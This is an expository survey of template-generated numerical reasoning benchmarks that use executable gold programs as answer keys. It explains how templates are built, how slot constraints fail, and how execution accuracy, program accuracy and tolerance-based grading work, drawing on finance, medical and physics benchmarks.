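# Template-generated question-answering benchmarks with executable programs as ground truth for numerical reasoning

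## What a template, a program and a source document are

Benchmarks for numerical reasoning test whether a language model can find the right numbers in a text or table, choose a calculation and carry it out. For many of them, people write every question and work out every answer by hand. For a template-generated benchmark, they write a question pattern once. Software then fills the pattern with names and numbers any number of times, and a program computes the correct answer each time. Researchers have built such benchmarks for school mathematics, company accounts, clinical scores and charts.

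Take an annual report that gives a company's revenue as 500 in 2023 and 520 in 2024, in millions of dollars. The question pattern reads:

> What was the percentage change in {item} from {year1} to {year2}?

The program subtracts the earlier value from the later one (520 − 500 = 20), then divides the result by the earlier value (20 ÷ 500 = 0.04), so the correct answer is 4.0%.

The pattern is a *template*, a fixed question with gaps for names, numbers or table items. Each gap is a *slot*, with a stated type and a range of permitted values. Here {item} takes a line of the accounts, and {year1} and {year2} take years, with {year1} the earlier. Filling every slot gives an *instance*, such as "What was the percentage change in revenue from 2023 to 2024?" The *gold program* is the executable program whose output counts as the correct answer ("gold" is the field's usual word for a reference answer).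 The *source document* is the report, page or chapter that a question's numbers come from, in this case the annual report. An *annotated value* is a number or answer for a document or question that was recorded independently of the program, either by a person or in an official tag. This independence matters because the program returns 4.0% for the inputs 500 and 520 whether or not those are the figures in the report.

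*Execution accuracy* is the share of questions on which a model's final answer matches the gold answer. *FINQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed *program accuracy* alongside it, which is the share of questions on which the model's program is mathematically equivalent to the gold program. Program accuracy therefore doesn't count a correct answer that the model reached by chance with a non-equivalent program.

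*Tolerance* is the largest numerical difference from the gold answer that a grader still marks correct. A loose tolerance can let a wrong calculation pass. Suppose a value grows from 500 to 520, a growth rate of 4%, but a model divides by the wrong year and gets 20 ÷ 520, or about 3.85%. A grader that accepts relative errors up to 5% will mark this correct, and will accept the same mistake whenever growth is below about 5.3%. *FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025), a set of finance templates, uses this tolerance, as does *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) for most of its medical formulas. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) has an answer checker for company filings that allows half a unit in the last reported digit. For a percentage with one decimal, that is 0.05 percentage points, so the wrong-year answer fails.

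The remaining terms concern overlap between a model's training data and the test. A *source-grouped split* puts all questions from one source document in either the training set or the test set. A *template-level split* does the same for all instances of one template, so a model trained on percentage-change questions is not tested on them. *Contamination* is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. *Resampling* is drawing new values for a template's slots to create new instances. For example, replacing 500 and 520 with 730 and 803 changes the answer to 10.0%.

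### Origins

Generating a question together with its answer is older than current language models. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced 20 small tasks known as bAbI. The software behind them simulated a world, much like a text adventure game, in which characters walked between rooms and picked things up. It wrote the story as the simulation ran and took the answer to "Where is the football?" from the state of the world, so nobody had to label anything. The language was very small, with about 150 words and typically four actors, six locations and three objects.

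A year later, *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) applied the approach to rendered pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and added "functional programs". Each question has its own program, a chain of basic functions that runs on a record of everything in the scene. "How many red things are there?" becomes count(filter_color(red, scene())). *CLEVR* generated nearly a million questions from 90 program patterns, each with about four wordings.

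With automatic filling, many combinations of slot values make bad questions. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" is *ill-posed* if several cubes are to the right of the sphere. It is *degenerate* if the scene holds only one cube, since the sphere is then irrelevant. The revenue template can fail in the same ways. If the report lists both product revenue and total revenue, the item "revenue" is ambiguous. If the table already prints the percentage change, a model can copy the answer without calculating.

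Four datasets from 2019 supplied most of the other elements of these benchmarks. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) did not use templates. Crowd workers wrote its roughly 96,600 questions about Wikipedia passages, mainly sports reports and history, and recorded answers but no programs. DROP contributed a large set of numerical questions over real text, split by passage, which is an early example of a source-grouped split.

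In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) invented every number in the DeepMind mathematics dataset. They produced two million training questions for each type of problem, from arithmetic to probability. Blind sampling also worked poorly here, because a random pair of linear equations rarely has whole-number solutions. For most problem types, they therefore sampled the answer first and built the question from it. They acknowledged that crowd workers would have produced more varied wording.

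*MathQA* (Amini, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) added operation sequences to about 37,000 existing word problems. Crowd workers wrote out each solution as a series of steps from a vocabulary of 58 operations. The annotation software accepted a sequence only if its result came very close to the recorded answer, and two of three validators then had to approve it. Because the program and the answer came from separate sources, comparing them could reveal a mistake in either one.

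In *PlotQA*, Methani, Ganguly and colleagues (2019) combined templates with real data. They collected 7,000 questions about charts from crowd workers, reduced them to 74 templates, and filled the templates with data from the World Bank, government sites and similar sources. The real labels fit badly into the templates. One early question contained the phrase "the race of the students(%) of Asian", and staff had to rephrase the templates and data labels by hand.

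### Why builders want programs

The most obvious reason is cost. Dua and colleagues spent about $60,000 on crowd work, or roughly 62 cents a question. Methani and colleagues paid 10 cents for each of their 7,000 crowd questions, or $700, and ended up with 28.9 million instances. The $700 excludes rephrasing by staff, which they describe as a lot of work. In a fully synthetic benchmark, the labels cost nothing beyond writing the software. *V-FiLLM* (Larsen, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) adds that no language model labels its data, so model errors don't enter the answer key.

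A program also records which numbers were used and what was done to them, which a bare answer such as "4.0%" does not show. Researchers can therefore sort questions by what they require. Larsen and colleagues represent each question as a tree of operations and use its depth as a measure of difficulty. Looking up one cell has depth 0, and taking the larger of two cells has depth 1. Accuracy fell by up to 51% as the trees grew deeper. The best model still answered about 98% of a mixed set correctly, so this kind of breakdown is most informative about weaker models.

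Once a fixed set of questions is public, it can end up in training data, and a high score may then partly reflect memorisation. Resampling a template produces questions with new answers, but the wording and the method of solution stay the same, so a model that has memorised how to calculate percentage change keeps its advantage.

### Three places the numbers can come from

The benchmarks fall into three families according to where the slot values originate.

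With *freely sampled numbers*, software invents a company instead of using a real annual report. For example, it draws 500 from a permitted range, draws a growth rate of 4% and computes 520. Xie and colleagues wrote five templates for each of 58 finance topics, with Python code that computes every intermediate step. Larsen and colleagues generate whole sets of accounts for 15 imaginary companies from 2020 to 2025, in which revenue grows or shrinks at sampled rates and costs stay in plausible proportion to it. They argue that real documents contain odd formatting, missing values and ambiguous phrasing, any of which might cause a wrong answer even if the model reasons well. Inventing the data gives full control over difficulty and an unlimited supply of questions, but it shows little about whether a model can read an actual report. Xie and colleagues therefore present their benchmark as a complement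 to tests on real documents.

A less obvious weakness is that the program may not match the English wording of the problem. Builders describe such answers as correct by construction, but construction guarantees only that the answer matches the program. Zhang (2024), in *Training and Evaluating Language Models with Template-based Data Generation*, had the language model GPT-4 write 7,473 templates and generated about 7.5 million problems from them, for use in training as well as testing. In one example, Emily has 15 apples, "buys 3 times more apples" and gives away 5. The program calculates that she buys 45 and has 55 left. A reader could just as well conclude that she has 45 in total after buying more, three times as many as before, and is left with 40. The problem still meets Zhang's standard for verification, which is that its code runs without error and produces a result.

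*Templates derived from seed questions* can be checked against an outside answer, which the Emily's apples example lacked. A *seed question* is an existing question with a known answer, and the builder turns it into a template by replacing its names and numbers with slots. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) did this for 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. For each question, the researchers marked the variables, their ranges and any conditions, such as a division coming out whole. Software then confirmed that no original number was left in the template, that the original numbers met the conditions, and that putting them back reproduced the original answer. The researchers also read ten random instances per template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. They generated 50 instances of each template,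 or 5,000 questions in all. Each has a counterpart in GSM8K, so a model's scores on the original and new numbers can be compared.

Reproducing the seed's answer, however, tests the program at only one point. If the revenue program mistakenly divided by the number of years, it would still return 4.0% for 2023 to 2024 and pass. It would give a wrong answer once resampling drew 2021 and 2024, which is presumably why the researchers also read instances by hand. A template is also only as varied as its seed questions, which are often already public. Changing the numbers without recomputing the answers is worse. Amini and colleagues found that AQuA, the collection they drew on, contained many near-copies that crowd workers had made from about 30,000 seed problems. The worked solutions did not always reflect the changes, so some were wrong.

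In the third family, *templates filled from annotated values in real documents*, 500 and 520 are figures that a company actually published. American company filings make this easy, because companies attach machine-readable tags, in a format called XBRL, that record what each figure is, its period and its unit. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, used the tags to build 1,000 questions over 90 filings. Most ask for a figure printed on one of the pages supplied, so they require little computation. Hall and colleagues also used the filings' records of which lines add up to which totals, which can serve as gold programs. One of their 600 questions asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. The table shows 34,550 for research and development and 27,601 for selling, general and administrative costs (in millions of dollars), with the total blanked out, and the answer is the sum, 62,151.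 Instead of filings, *DRBENCHER* (2026) describes running formulas on values from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and computing the answer before the question is written.

In Nandula's tests of small open models on real filings, many wrong answers came with a genuine quotation from the filing and passed every automatic check. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, and 30% came from the wrong column or period of the correct line. A benchmark built on tidy synthetic tables would give models fewer chances to make these mistakes than one built on real documents.

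The drawbacks are in the wording and the labels. Nandula had an AI assistant check samples of 100 questions against the filings. The first three rounds scored 87, 76 and 96, below the required 98, because of how the questions were phrased. The assistant judged all 400 values in the four rounds correct, but Nandula did not check the full sample independently.

Extracted values are less dependable than official tags. For MedCalc-Bench, Khandekar and colleagues had GPT-4 extract measurements from patient notes and medical professionals correct them. Programs for 55 clinical calculators then computed the answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit that flagged 279 of the 1,047 test answers as likely errors, some of them caused by wrongly extracted values. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026)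 lists more than 20 faults in the programs themselves, including a unit conversion that multiplied instead of dividing.

Resampling is also largely unavailable here. A builder can ask about another line or another pair of years, but cannot change 520 to 610 without falsifying the report, so any numbers not already in it must come from new filings.

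## How questions are generated from templates

A builder who invents the numbers for a template also has to decide which combinations of them to allow. Take the revenue template without a real annual report behind it. The two revenue figures are now slots as well, and software prints them in a small table above the question. The builder's work then goes like this:

1. Choose the question type, here percentage change between two years.
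2. Write the question pattern and the gold program.
3. Give every slot a type. The two new slots, {value1} and {value2}, take whole millions of dollars.
4. Set a range for each slot, such as 100 to 999 for the two values, and add constraints that link slots, like the rule that {year1} comes before {year2}. If answers should be exact to one decimal place, the division has to come out that way. A template about two companies needs two different names, and one about money left after spending needs a positive result.
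5. Let software draw a value for every slot. If the draw breaks a constraint, the software discards it and draws again.
6. Insert the accepted values into the pattern, run the program to get the answer, and store both along with the random seed.

The seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed and code always produce the same draws. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a test of how well AI agents follow procedures, identifies each instance by its template, difficulty level and seed, which are enough to rebuild the prompt and the expected answer. If the generator later changes, these three values may no longer produce the same prompt and answer, so it is safer to store the slot values too.

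In symbols, θ is a complete set of slot values, P is the probability distribution it comes from, T is the function that writes the question, and V is the gold program. Making one instance takes three steps:

```
1. draw θ from P
2. if θ is not valid, go back to step 1
3. x = T(θ)   the question
   y = V(θ)   the correct answer
```

For the running example, θ is (revenue, 2023, 2024, 500, 520), x is the table with its question, and y is 4.0%.

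Rejecting draws changes how often different numbers appear. Suppose P gives every whole number from 100 to 999 the same chance, and the builder only accepts percentage changes with at most one decimal place. A base-year revenue of 500 million passes with any later figure, because each million of difference is exactly 0.2% of the base, while a base of 503 million passes only if revenue doesn't change. The accepted questions therefore contain far more round base values than P alone would produce, which makes the calculations easier. A builder who wants ordinary-looking accounts can drop this constraint and ask for a rounded answer instead.

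### What a careless slot does

The revenue template can give wrong answers for other items, because {item} can take any line of the accounts, including net income, which can be negative. Suppose a company loses 50 million dollars in 2023 and earns 25 million in 2024. The program computes (25 − (−50)) ÷ (−50) and returns −150%, even though net income rose by 75 million. If the loss instead grows from 50 to 100 million, the program returns +100%. Percentage change has no sensible meaning when the base year is a loss, but the code runs without an error and the wrong answer goes into the answer key. A base value of zero, by contrast, would crash the program. Requiring a positive {value1} prevents both problems, but a builder who tests the template only on revenue, which is practically never negative, may never notice that this check is missing.

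Published benchmarks contain such errors. *SymPyBench* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2026) generates university physics problems by varying the numbers in existing ones, typically by 20% to 50%. One printed example describes an atomic nucleus with 1.3 protons, probably because the software increased a single proton by 30%. The electric field formula also works with fractions, so the program ran without an error, and only restricting that slot to whole numbers would have prevented the mistake.

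Sometimes each value is reasonable by itself but the combination is impossible. Another of their problems is to find the resistance of a winch motor, which the program calculates from the power the motor draws minus the power that goes into lifting. In one instance, the motor draws 1,438.5 watts (13.7 amperes at 105 volts) and uses 1,301.8 watts for lifting. At 12 amperes, with the other inputs unchanged, it would draw 1,260 watts, less than the lifting power, and the program would return a negative resistance. Setting a range for each slot separately cannot rule this out, so the template needs a constraint that links all five inputs.

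### How wide the number ranges should be

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K questions into templates. One of these questions asks the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. A template for this question needs slots for the two prices, the threshold and the length of the call. It also needs at least two conditions: the second price must be lower than the first, because the text says that the price drops, and the call must last longer than the threshold.

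The researchers kept the ranges close to the original numbers because they wanted to test logic more than arithmetic. But the conditions eliminate many values, and a narrow range can leave too few valid combinations for 50 instances, so the researchers widened the ranges slightly. This made three-digit answers more common and shorter answers less common.

Wider number ranges might lower a model's score simply because it has to multiply larger numbers. In one check, two models answered bare arithmetic questions such as "What is x plus y?", with at least 1,000 cases for each operation and answer length. Addition was nearly perfect up to four digits. Another check looked at the calculations within the written solutions of Gemma2-9B-it, a small open model tuned to follow instructions. It got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the template questions. If errors are independent, a solution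 with four calculations would have no arithmetic errors 95.7% of the time at the first rate and 93.4% at the second. If any such error makes the final answer wrong, the wider ranges could explain about two points of a difference in this model's scores, but not a large drop.

### Drawing questions from company filings

With real documents, sampling means choosing which facts to ask about. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) contains 540 questions in 12 families, built over a frozen collection of 2,163 documents from the US regulator's database. One family asks about a company's debt, another about the share holdings that large investment managers report every quarter. For each family, written rules produce a pool of candidate questions. Software then draws from the pool by *seeded stratified sampling*, which divides the candidates into groups by company, year and other parameters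 and spreads the draws across the groups. The 60 questions on earnings per share include 9 to 13 for each year from 2022 to 2026.

In the notation above, P is now chosen from a finite list, and most validity checks happen while the rules build that list. The rules exclude quarters for which a company restated its earnings per share, and groups of investment managers whose ties to each other are unclear.

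The balanced sample of 30 investment managers came from 111 candidates under a rule that favoured awkward reports, such as those with later amendments or holdings shared between firms. This makes the test demanding, but a model's score doesn't estimate how often it would be right about a typical manager.

A template can also run short of data to fill it. Managers reported values in thousands of dollars before 3 January 2023 and in dollars since then. Only one pair of consecutive quarters straddles the change, so all 40 questions about it use that pair. The 60 questions about the combined holdings of affiliated managers draw on only nine usable groups. In 24 of these questions, no other member's holdings count, so a model that ignores the affiliates and gives the main manager's reported total is correct. This resembles the degenerate questions in *CLEVR*, where part of the question made no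 difference to the answer.

Most of the human work goes into the rules. Zhu and colleagues list 216 that affect the answers. Of those, 22 follow an outside authority, such as the instructions for a reporting form. The other 194 are their own choices, and an author confirmed each one. For example, in 9 of the 12 questions on long-term debt, the answer includes the part due within a year. Other reasonable choices would give different answers. A financial analyst reviewed 200 questions from an early version and judged 96.1% of the individual answer fields correct, and the team then fixed the errors. A programmer who had not seen the code then reimplemented the written rules and got the same result for 443 of 444 fields. This is good evidence that the code follows the rules, but it doesn't test whether the rules are a correct reading of the filings.

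### Templates written by language models

Writing and annotating templates by hand is slow, so Zhang had GPT-4 do it. Each template in the resulting dataset, TemplateGSM, produces 1,000 problems on average. In a published sample, someone sells a number of items in one month and a percentage of that number in the next, and the solver must find the total. Software picks the name, item, months and place from lists, and a separate function generates the two numbers.

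The last line of the sample rounds the total to a whole number. If the seller sells 15 items and then 50% as many, the exact total is 22.5, but the code records 22. Unless the function that supplies the numbers excludes such pairs, the rounding hides an impossible question that a divisibility constraint would have rejected. Zhang describes no human review of the templates, and an error in one can affect every problem made from it.

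Imani and colleagues also use a language model, but they start from openly licensed physics problems with known answers. The model restates each problem in a standard form, replaces the numbers with slots, writes three phrasings and produces a Python function for the solution. The pipeline keeps a function only if it reproduces the original answer, which about 88% did after the researchers refined their prompts. People then reviewed all the problems but still missed the template that produced 1.3 protons. Reading a problem with its original numbers doesn't show what values will later be drawn for its slots, so reviewers also need to check some awkward draws.

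### Questions built from formulas

A builder can also start with a formula and write the question last. For *FinMathBench*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model with web search to collect financial formulas. Two experts removed duplicates and filled gaps, which left 148 formulas. For each one, experts supplied a script, the constraints, and every variable's unit and range, and marked which variables must be whole numbers. Software draws the inputs, runs the script and checks that the result also falls within its range, repeating this until every condition holds.

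The software then hides one of the values and makes it the answer. With simple interest (interest = principal × rate × time), it can hide the interest, so the solver multiplies, or the time, so the solver divides the interest by principal × rate. One script therefore produces several different problems, and the 148 formulas gave 424 questions. When working step by step without running code, all 40 models scored lower on questions where the hidden value was not the one people usually calculate.

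Here a language model writes each question around the chosen values instead of filling in a fixed template. It adds other financial terms related to the formula as decoys, and software requests a new text if any given value is missing. Experts still judged 22 of the 424 questions wrong (5.2%) and polished the wording of another 18. People can check a fixed template's wording once and reuse it, but each question written by a model needs its own check, so the expert time required grows with the number of questions.

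The ranges used to draw random values also caused problems. One question gives a fund's subscription fee as 10.89%, although such fees are normally below 5%. Of the 34 models that mentioned the fee, 11 changed it to 0.1089%. He and colleagues consider this dangerous, since extreme values do occur in a financial crisis. But this value was drawn at random, and a human analyst might well suspect a misprint. With ranges this wide, the benchmark tests whether a model accepts implausible values as well as whether it calculates correctly.

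### Making questions harder

The simplest way to make a question harder is to add clauses. In the phone call example, Mirzadeh and colleagues add a clause that lowers the price again, to $0.30 per minute after 25 minutes, which brings the cost of the call down to $24. A second clause gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers the cost to $18. Across all the templates, Gemma2-9B-it scored 79.1% on the standard questions, 68.1% with one extra clause and 41.8% with two. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, fell less, from 94.9% to 93.9% and then 88.0%.

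They read the accelerating fall in accuracy as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning, because the number of steps grows only linearly. But they also note that a clause does not always add exactly one step. In the phone example, the first extra clause adds a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition, and the second adds a comparison and a discount. Because clauses differ this much, the accelerating fall is weak evidence about how the models work.

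He and colleagues make harder questions by chaining questions together. Software finds a question whose answer has the same unit as an input of another question, then replaces that input with a reference to the first answer. For example, the 4.0% from a revenue question could become the interest rate in a loan question. After each substitution, the software runs the scripts again and checks the ranges. The combined question does not have to make business sense.

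Accuracy falls steeply as these chains get longer. Some drop is inevitable because a model has to get every step right. If a model solves 72.9% of single-formula questions, and chaining adds no difficulty of its own, it should solve 53.1% (0.729²) of two-formula chains. The table compares this prediction with the reported scores of two models that worked step by step without running code.

| Formulas in the question | GPT-4o, predicted | GPT-4o, reported | Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported |
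| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 72.9% | – | 88.4% |
| 2 | 53.1% | 51.3% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 38.7% | 46.9% | 69.1% | 69.6% |
| 4 | 28.2% | 14.0% | 61.1% | 42.1% |

On questions with up to three formulas, the models did about as well as predicted or better. Only the four-formula questions look harder than their individual formulas would suggest, and there are just 57 of them. The prediction is rough because the sets contain different mixes of formulas, but most of the drop seems to come from having more chances to make a mistake.

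Adding steps to a question usually adds calculations too, so it is hard to tell which one lowers a model's score. *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) controls the two separately in puzzles generated from invented facts and rules, such as a rule that one person's score is three times another's minus nine. One group of settings controls the logic, including how many rules the solver must apply in sequence and how many conditions each rule has. Another controls the range of the numbers and the kinds of calculation. The software also adds irrelevant facts, rejecting any that conflict with existing ones so that each puzzle has a single answer. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, answered 33.2% of puzzles correctly when both the logic and the calculations were easy. Harder logic and harder calculations lowered its accuracy by similar amounts, to 14.0% and 11.6% respectively, and combining them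 lowered it to 3.0%.

### More instances are not more kinds of problem

Resampling the revenue template a million times produces a million questions about percentage change. The extra questions measure more precisely how well a model handles that calculation, but they don't test depreciation or compound interest.

The same limit applies to the statistics. Suppose a model always solves 80 of 100 templates and always fails the other 20, whatever the numbers. It scores 80% with one instance of each template and 80% with 50. If the templates are a random sample of the problems that matter, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points, in both cases. Someone who treated the 5,000 instances as independent questions would calculate 0.6 points, about seven times too little. In general, with K templates and n instances of each, the variance of the score is

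B/K + W/(Kn),

where B is the variance of the model's success rate between templates and W is the average variance within a template. More instances shrink the second term and leave the first untouched.

A benchmark can have far fewer distinct problems than instances. Imani and colleagues report 15,045 instances, of which 33.80% are mechanics, 26.76% are electricity and magnetism, and the rest are split among four smaller fields. All six percentages match fractions with a denominator of 71 (24/71, 19/71 and so on), which suggests that the benchmark may have only 71 underlying problems, with about 212 instances of each.

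## How programs serve as the answer key

One gold program produces the answers for every instance of a template, so the benchmark depends heavily on how builders write that program and how a grader compares a model's work with it. The usual reference point is *FINQA*, from 2021. Chen and colleagues hired eleven finance professionals to write its questions one at a time, rather than generating them from templates. But each question has a gold program in a small, fixed language, and later builders borrowed both the programs and the scores that go with them.

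### FinQA's programs

The professionals worked from earnings reports that large US companies published between 1999 and 2019. Chen and colleagues kept only pages with at most one table, and dropped tables that were long or had complicated layouts. For each page, a professional wrote up to two questions, marked the sentences and table rows that held the necessary facts, and wrote a program of up to five steps. Each question cost about $2. The resulting dataset has 8,281 questions on 2,789 pages, and no report appears in both the training and test data.

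The language has ten operations. Six work on numbers: `add`, `subtract`, `multiply`, `divide`, `exp` (raise one number to the power of another) and `greater` (test whether one number is larger than another). The other four, `table-sum`, `table-average`, `table-max` and `table-min`, take the name of a table row and work on all the numbers in it. The symbol #n stands for the result of an earlier step, counting from #0. The program for the revenue question is:

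```
subtract(520, 500), divide(#0, 500)
```

Here #0 is the 20 from the first step.

Of the real programs, 59.10% have one step, 32.71% have two, and 8.19% have three or more. Division makes up 45.29% of all operations because financial analysts calculate many ratios. Subtraction makes up 28.20%, addition 14.98%, and multiplication 5.82%, which leaves less than 6% for the other six operations.

A written program also lets a reader find mistakes in the key and see their cause, which the answer alone would not show. One printed question asks for the net change in a company's tax positions in 2014. The gold program adds the year's increase (53,818) and decrease (−36,528) to get 17,290, then adds 157 for interest and penalties. But 157 is the balance of interest and penalties at the end of 2014, which had fallen by 85 from 242 a year earlier. The net change should therefore be 17,290 without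 interest and penalties or 17,205 with them, and the key's 17,447 appears to be wrong.

To check the annotations, Chen and colleagues had two other finance professionals answer 200 random questions and write their own programs. On average, the professionals matched the gold answer on 91.16% of questions and the gold program on 87.49%. Crowd workers without financial training matched them on 50.68% and 48.17%. Of the roughly 9% of answers where the professionals disagreed with the key, some are presumably their mistakes and others errors in the key, but the averages don't separate the two. This makes 91% a poor estimate of the highest possible score, since a model could exceed it by learning the original annotators' habits.

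To build *CONVFINQA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) split the multi-step programs into single steps and had experts write a question for each, which gave 3,892 conversations with 14,115 questions. They kept the same program language and the same two scores. Experts reached 89.44% execution accuracy and 86.34% program accuracy.

### A small language or general Python

Koncel-Kedziorski, Krumdick and colleagues (2023), in *BizBench*, supplied Python solutions for 5,513 of the *FINQA* questions. In their style, the revenue program looks like this:

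```
revenue_2024 = 520
revenue_2023 = 500
change = revenue_2024 - revenue_2023
answer = change / revenue_2023 * 100
```

Python can express much more than *FINQA*'s small language. One *BizBench* problem asks for the present value, at a discount rate of 10%, of a project that costs $500 today and pays $500 after five years and another $500 after ten. Python does this in five short lines, while *FINQA*'s language needs at least six steps, more than its annotators could enter. *FINQA*'s language also cannot apply a rule conditionally. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hedge fund that charges an extra fee only on profits above a threshold. Its Python function handles this with `max(0, ...)`, which has no equivalent in *FINQA*'s language.

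Programs in the small language are easier to compare than Python programs. Software can replace the numbers with symbols and use algebra to test whether two formulas are equivalent, but no procedure can test equivalence for every pair of Python programs. A practical substitute is to run both programs on many inputs. In one task from Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, a model's function must match the gold function on 100 random inputs. A program that divides by the wrong year's revenue might match on one input by luck, but it won't match on all 100. This method suits templates well because they make new inputs easy to generate.

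*BankMathBench* (2026) compares programs to build the answer key itself. Language models write two executable solutions to each problem, and the software keeps the problem only if the results agree. This catches a mistake in one solution, but not a misreading of the problem that both share.

The program `subtract(520, 500)` doesn't show which row, year or unit its numbers belong to. Python's variable names supply this information, but running the code doesn't test whether the names are accurate. In an example printed in *BizBench*, `revenue_2022` and `revenue_2021` hold 28.9 and 27.8 billion dollars. The passage gives these as fourth-quarter figures, but the question asks about revenue "from 2021 to 2022", which most readers would take to mean full years. Looking up values by their row and column labels, as the code in another *BizBench* task does, is safer because a reviewer can trace each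 number to its cell.

### Two scores with opposite errors

Execution accuracy compares final answers, while program accuracy compares the methods used to reach them. Chen and colleagues warn that execution accuracy tends to overestimate a model's performance and program accuracy tends to underestimate it.

In one of their examples, the model's program reaches the correct answer by a faulty method. A company had 762 non-vested shares in 2009 and 713 in 2010, with an average value of $42 per share in both years. The question asks for the percentage change in their total value. The gold program multiplies shares by value for each year and compares the totals. The model's program leaves out the value and compares only 713 with 762. Both give −6.4%, but only because the value per share didn't change. If it had risen to $45, the total would have gone up by about 0.3%, and the model's method would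 still have given −6.4%.

Program accuracy should catch this shortcut, but only if the checker treats the two table cells as separate quantities. If it gives both 42s the same symbol, they cancel, and the two programs count as equivalent.

The opposite error occurs when a question has several valid solutions. Suppose the annual report also states that revenue rose by 20 million dollars. Then `divide(20, 500)` correctly gives 4.0%, but it counts as wrong under program accuracy because it uses a number that isn't in the gold program. Changes in order don't affect the score, since a + b and b + a are algebraically equal.

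The execution and program scores were close. The best model scored 61.24% on execution and 58.86% on programs, so about 4% of its correct answers came with a program that didn't match the reference. The share was the same for the professionals. Their mismatches were more likely to be valid alternative programs than lucky answers, but the model's could be either.

Program accuracy can be measured only if the model writes its solution in the benchmark's language, but many current models reason in ordinary text. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), for instance, reports only "post-rounding accuracy" on *FINQA*. Without a program to compare, a grader can't tell from a single question whether a wrong method happened to produce the right answer. Resampling a template helps because a wrong method rarely keeps producing right answers when the numbers change.

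### Units, signs and rounding

Even comparing two final answers takes care. For the revenue question, *FINQA*'s program returns 0.04 and the Python version returns 4.0, so a grader without a rule for percentages will treat one of them as wrong by a factor of 100. A similar problem arises when a report gives one amount in billions and another in millions. *FINQA*'s programs convert between them with constants such as `const_1000`.

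An experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests that answer format can greatly affect scores. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.88% on the test questions of *BizBench*'s Python version of *FINQA*. Tang and colleagues then corrected or clarified 113 of the 795 questions, specified units, signs, percentage formats and decimal places, and cut the tolerance from 1% to 0.2%. The score rose to 87.42%. The 113 questions are 14.2% of the set, so changing them can account for at most 14.2 points of the 26.5-point gain, and a narrower tolerance cannot raise a score. Most of the remaining gain, at least 12 points, therefore probably came from specifying the answer format.

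They also criticise Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FinanceMath*, for disregarding units and signs. Under that rule, a model that reports an 8.1 million dollar increase in revenue can get credit even if revenue fell by that amount. But if signs count, the question has to state which way to subtract, or the model can only guess. In one problem from *FinChain*, the gold solution subtracts the new value from the old one, so a decrease comes out positive. A model that subtracted in the usual order got a negative number, and the reviewers recorded a sign error.

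Rounding matters most when the answer is small. The investment project above is worth $3.23, and the answer must be given to the nearest dollar, so the key is 3. A model that calculates correctly but answers 3.23 is 7.7% off, which exceeds even a 5% tolerance.

### FinChain scores every step

*FinChain* extends the answer key from the final number to the whole solution, including every intermediate result. For the revenue question, the key would list 20 and then 4.0%. Xie and colleagues built 290 templates with help from language models, and financial experts reviewed them. Each topic has two basic templates, two intermediate and one advanced, which average about two, three and four steps respectively. Ten instances of each template make 2,900 test questions.

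The score, ChainEval, works as follows:

1. Software splits the model's answer into steps and extracts the result of each.
2. It compares gold steps with model steps. A pair's score is s × m, where s measures how similar the wording is, and m is 1 if the results differ by at most 5% of the gold value and 0 otherwise.
3. It lines up the two solutions in order, using a method that allows for extra or missing steps. This gives an alignment score D between 0 and 1.
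4. It sets F to 1 if the final answer is within 5% of the gold answer, and to 0 otherwise.

The result is

ChainEval = 0.9 × D + 0.1 × F.

ChainEval's weights were chosen to fit financial experts' ratings. Across 100 model responses, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.655 with the experts' judgment of the reasoning, where 1 would be perfect agreement. ROUGE-2, a common measure of word overlap, reached 0.469.

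ChainEval can still reject a valid alternative, just as program accuracy can. Suppose a model computes 520 ÷ 500 = 1.04 and then 1.04 − 1 = 4.0%. The final answer is right, but the first pair of steps scores 0 because the model's result is 1.04 and the key's is 20. If the wording similarity is 0.8 throughout, and the penalty for pairing two steps is 1 minus their score, D is 0.4 and ChainEval is 0.46. A solution that follows the same steps as the key gets 0.82. An incorrect solution that computes 520 − 500 = 20 and then divides by the wrong year's figure also gets 0.82, more than the valid alternative, because the tolerance accepts its answer of 3.85%.

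### What a 5% tolerance lets through

A short calculation gives the growth limit for the wrong-year mistake. If g is the true growth rate, dividing by the later year's revenue gives g ÷ (1 + g). The relative error is then

(g − g/(1 + g)) ÷ g = g/(1 + g).

The right-hand side is the wrong answer. With a 5% tolerance and positive growth, the grader therefore accepts the mistake whenever the wrong answer is at most 5%, or true growth is at most 0.05 ÷ 0.95, about 5.3%. If a template drew growth rates evenly between 0% and 20%, and a model always divided by the wrong year, the grader would still mark about 26% of its answers correct. The cutoff for true growth falls to about 1.0% with a 1% tolerance and about 0.2% with a 0.2% tolerance.

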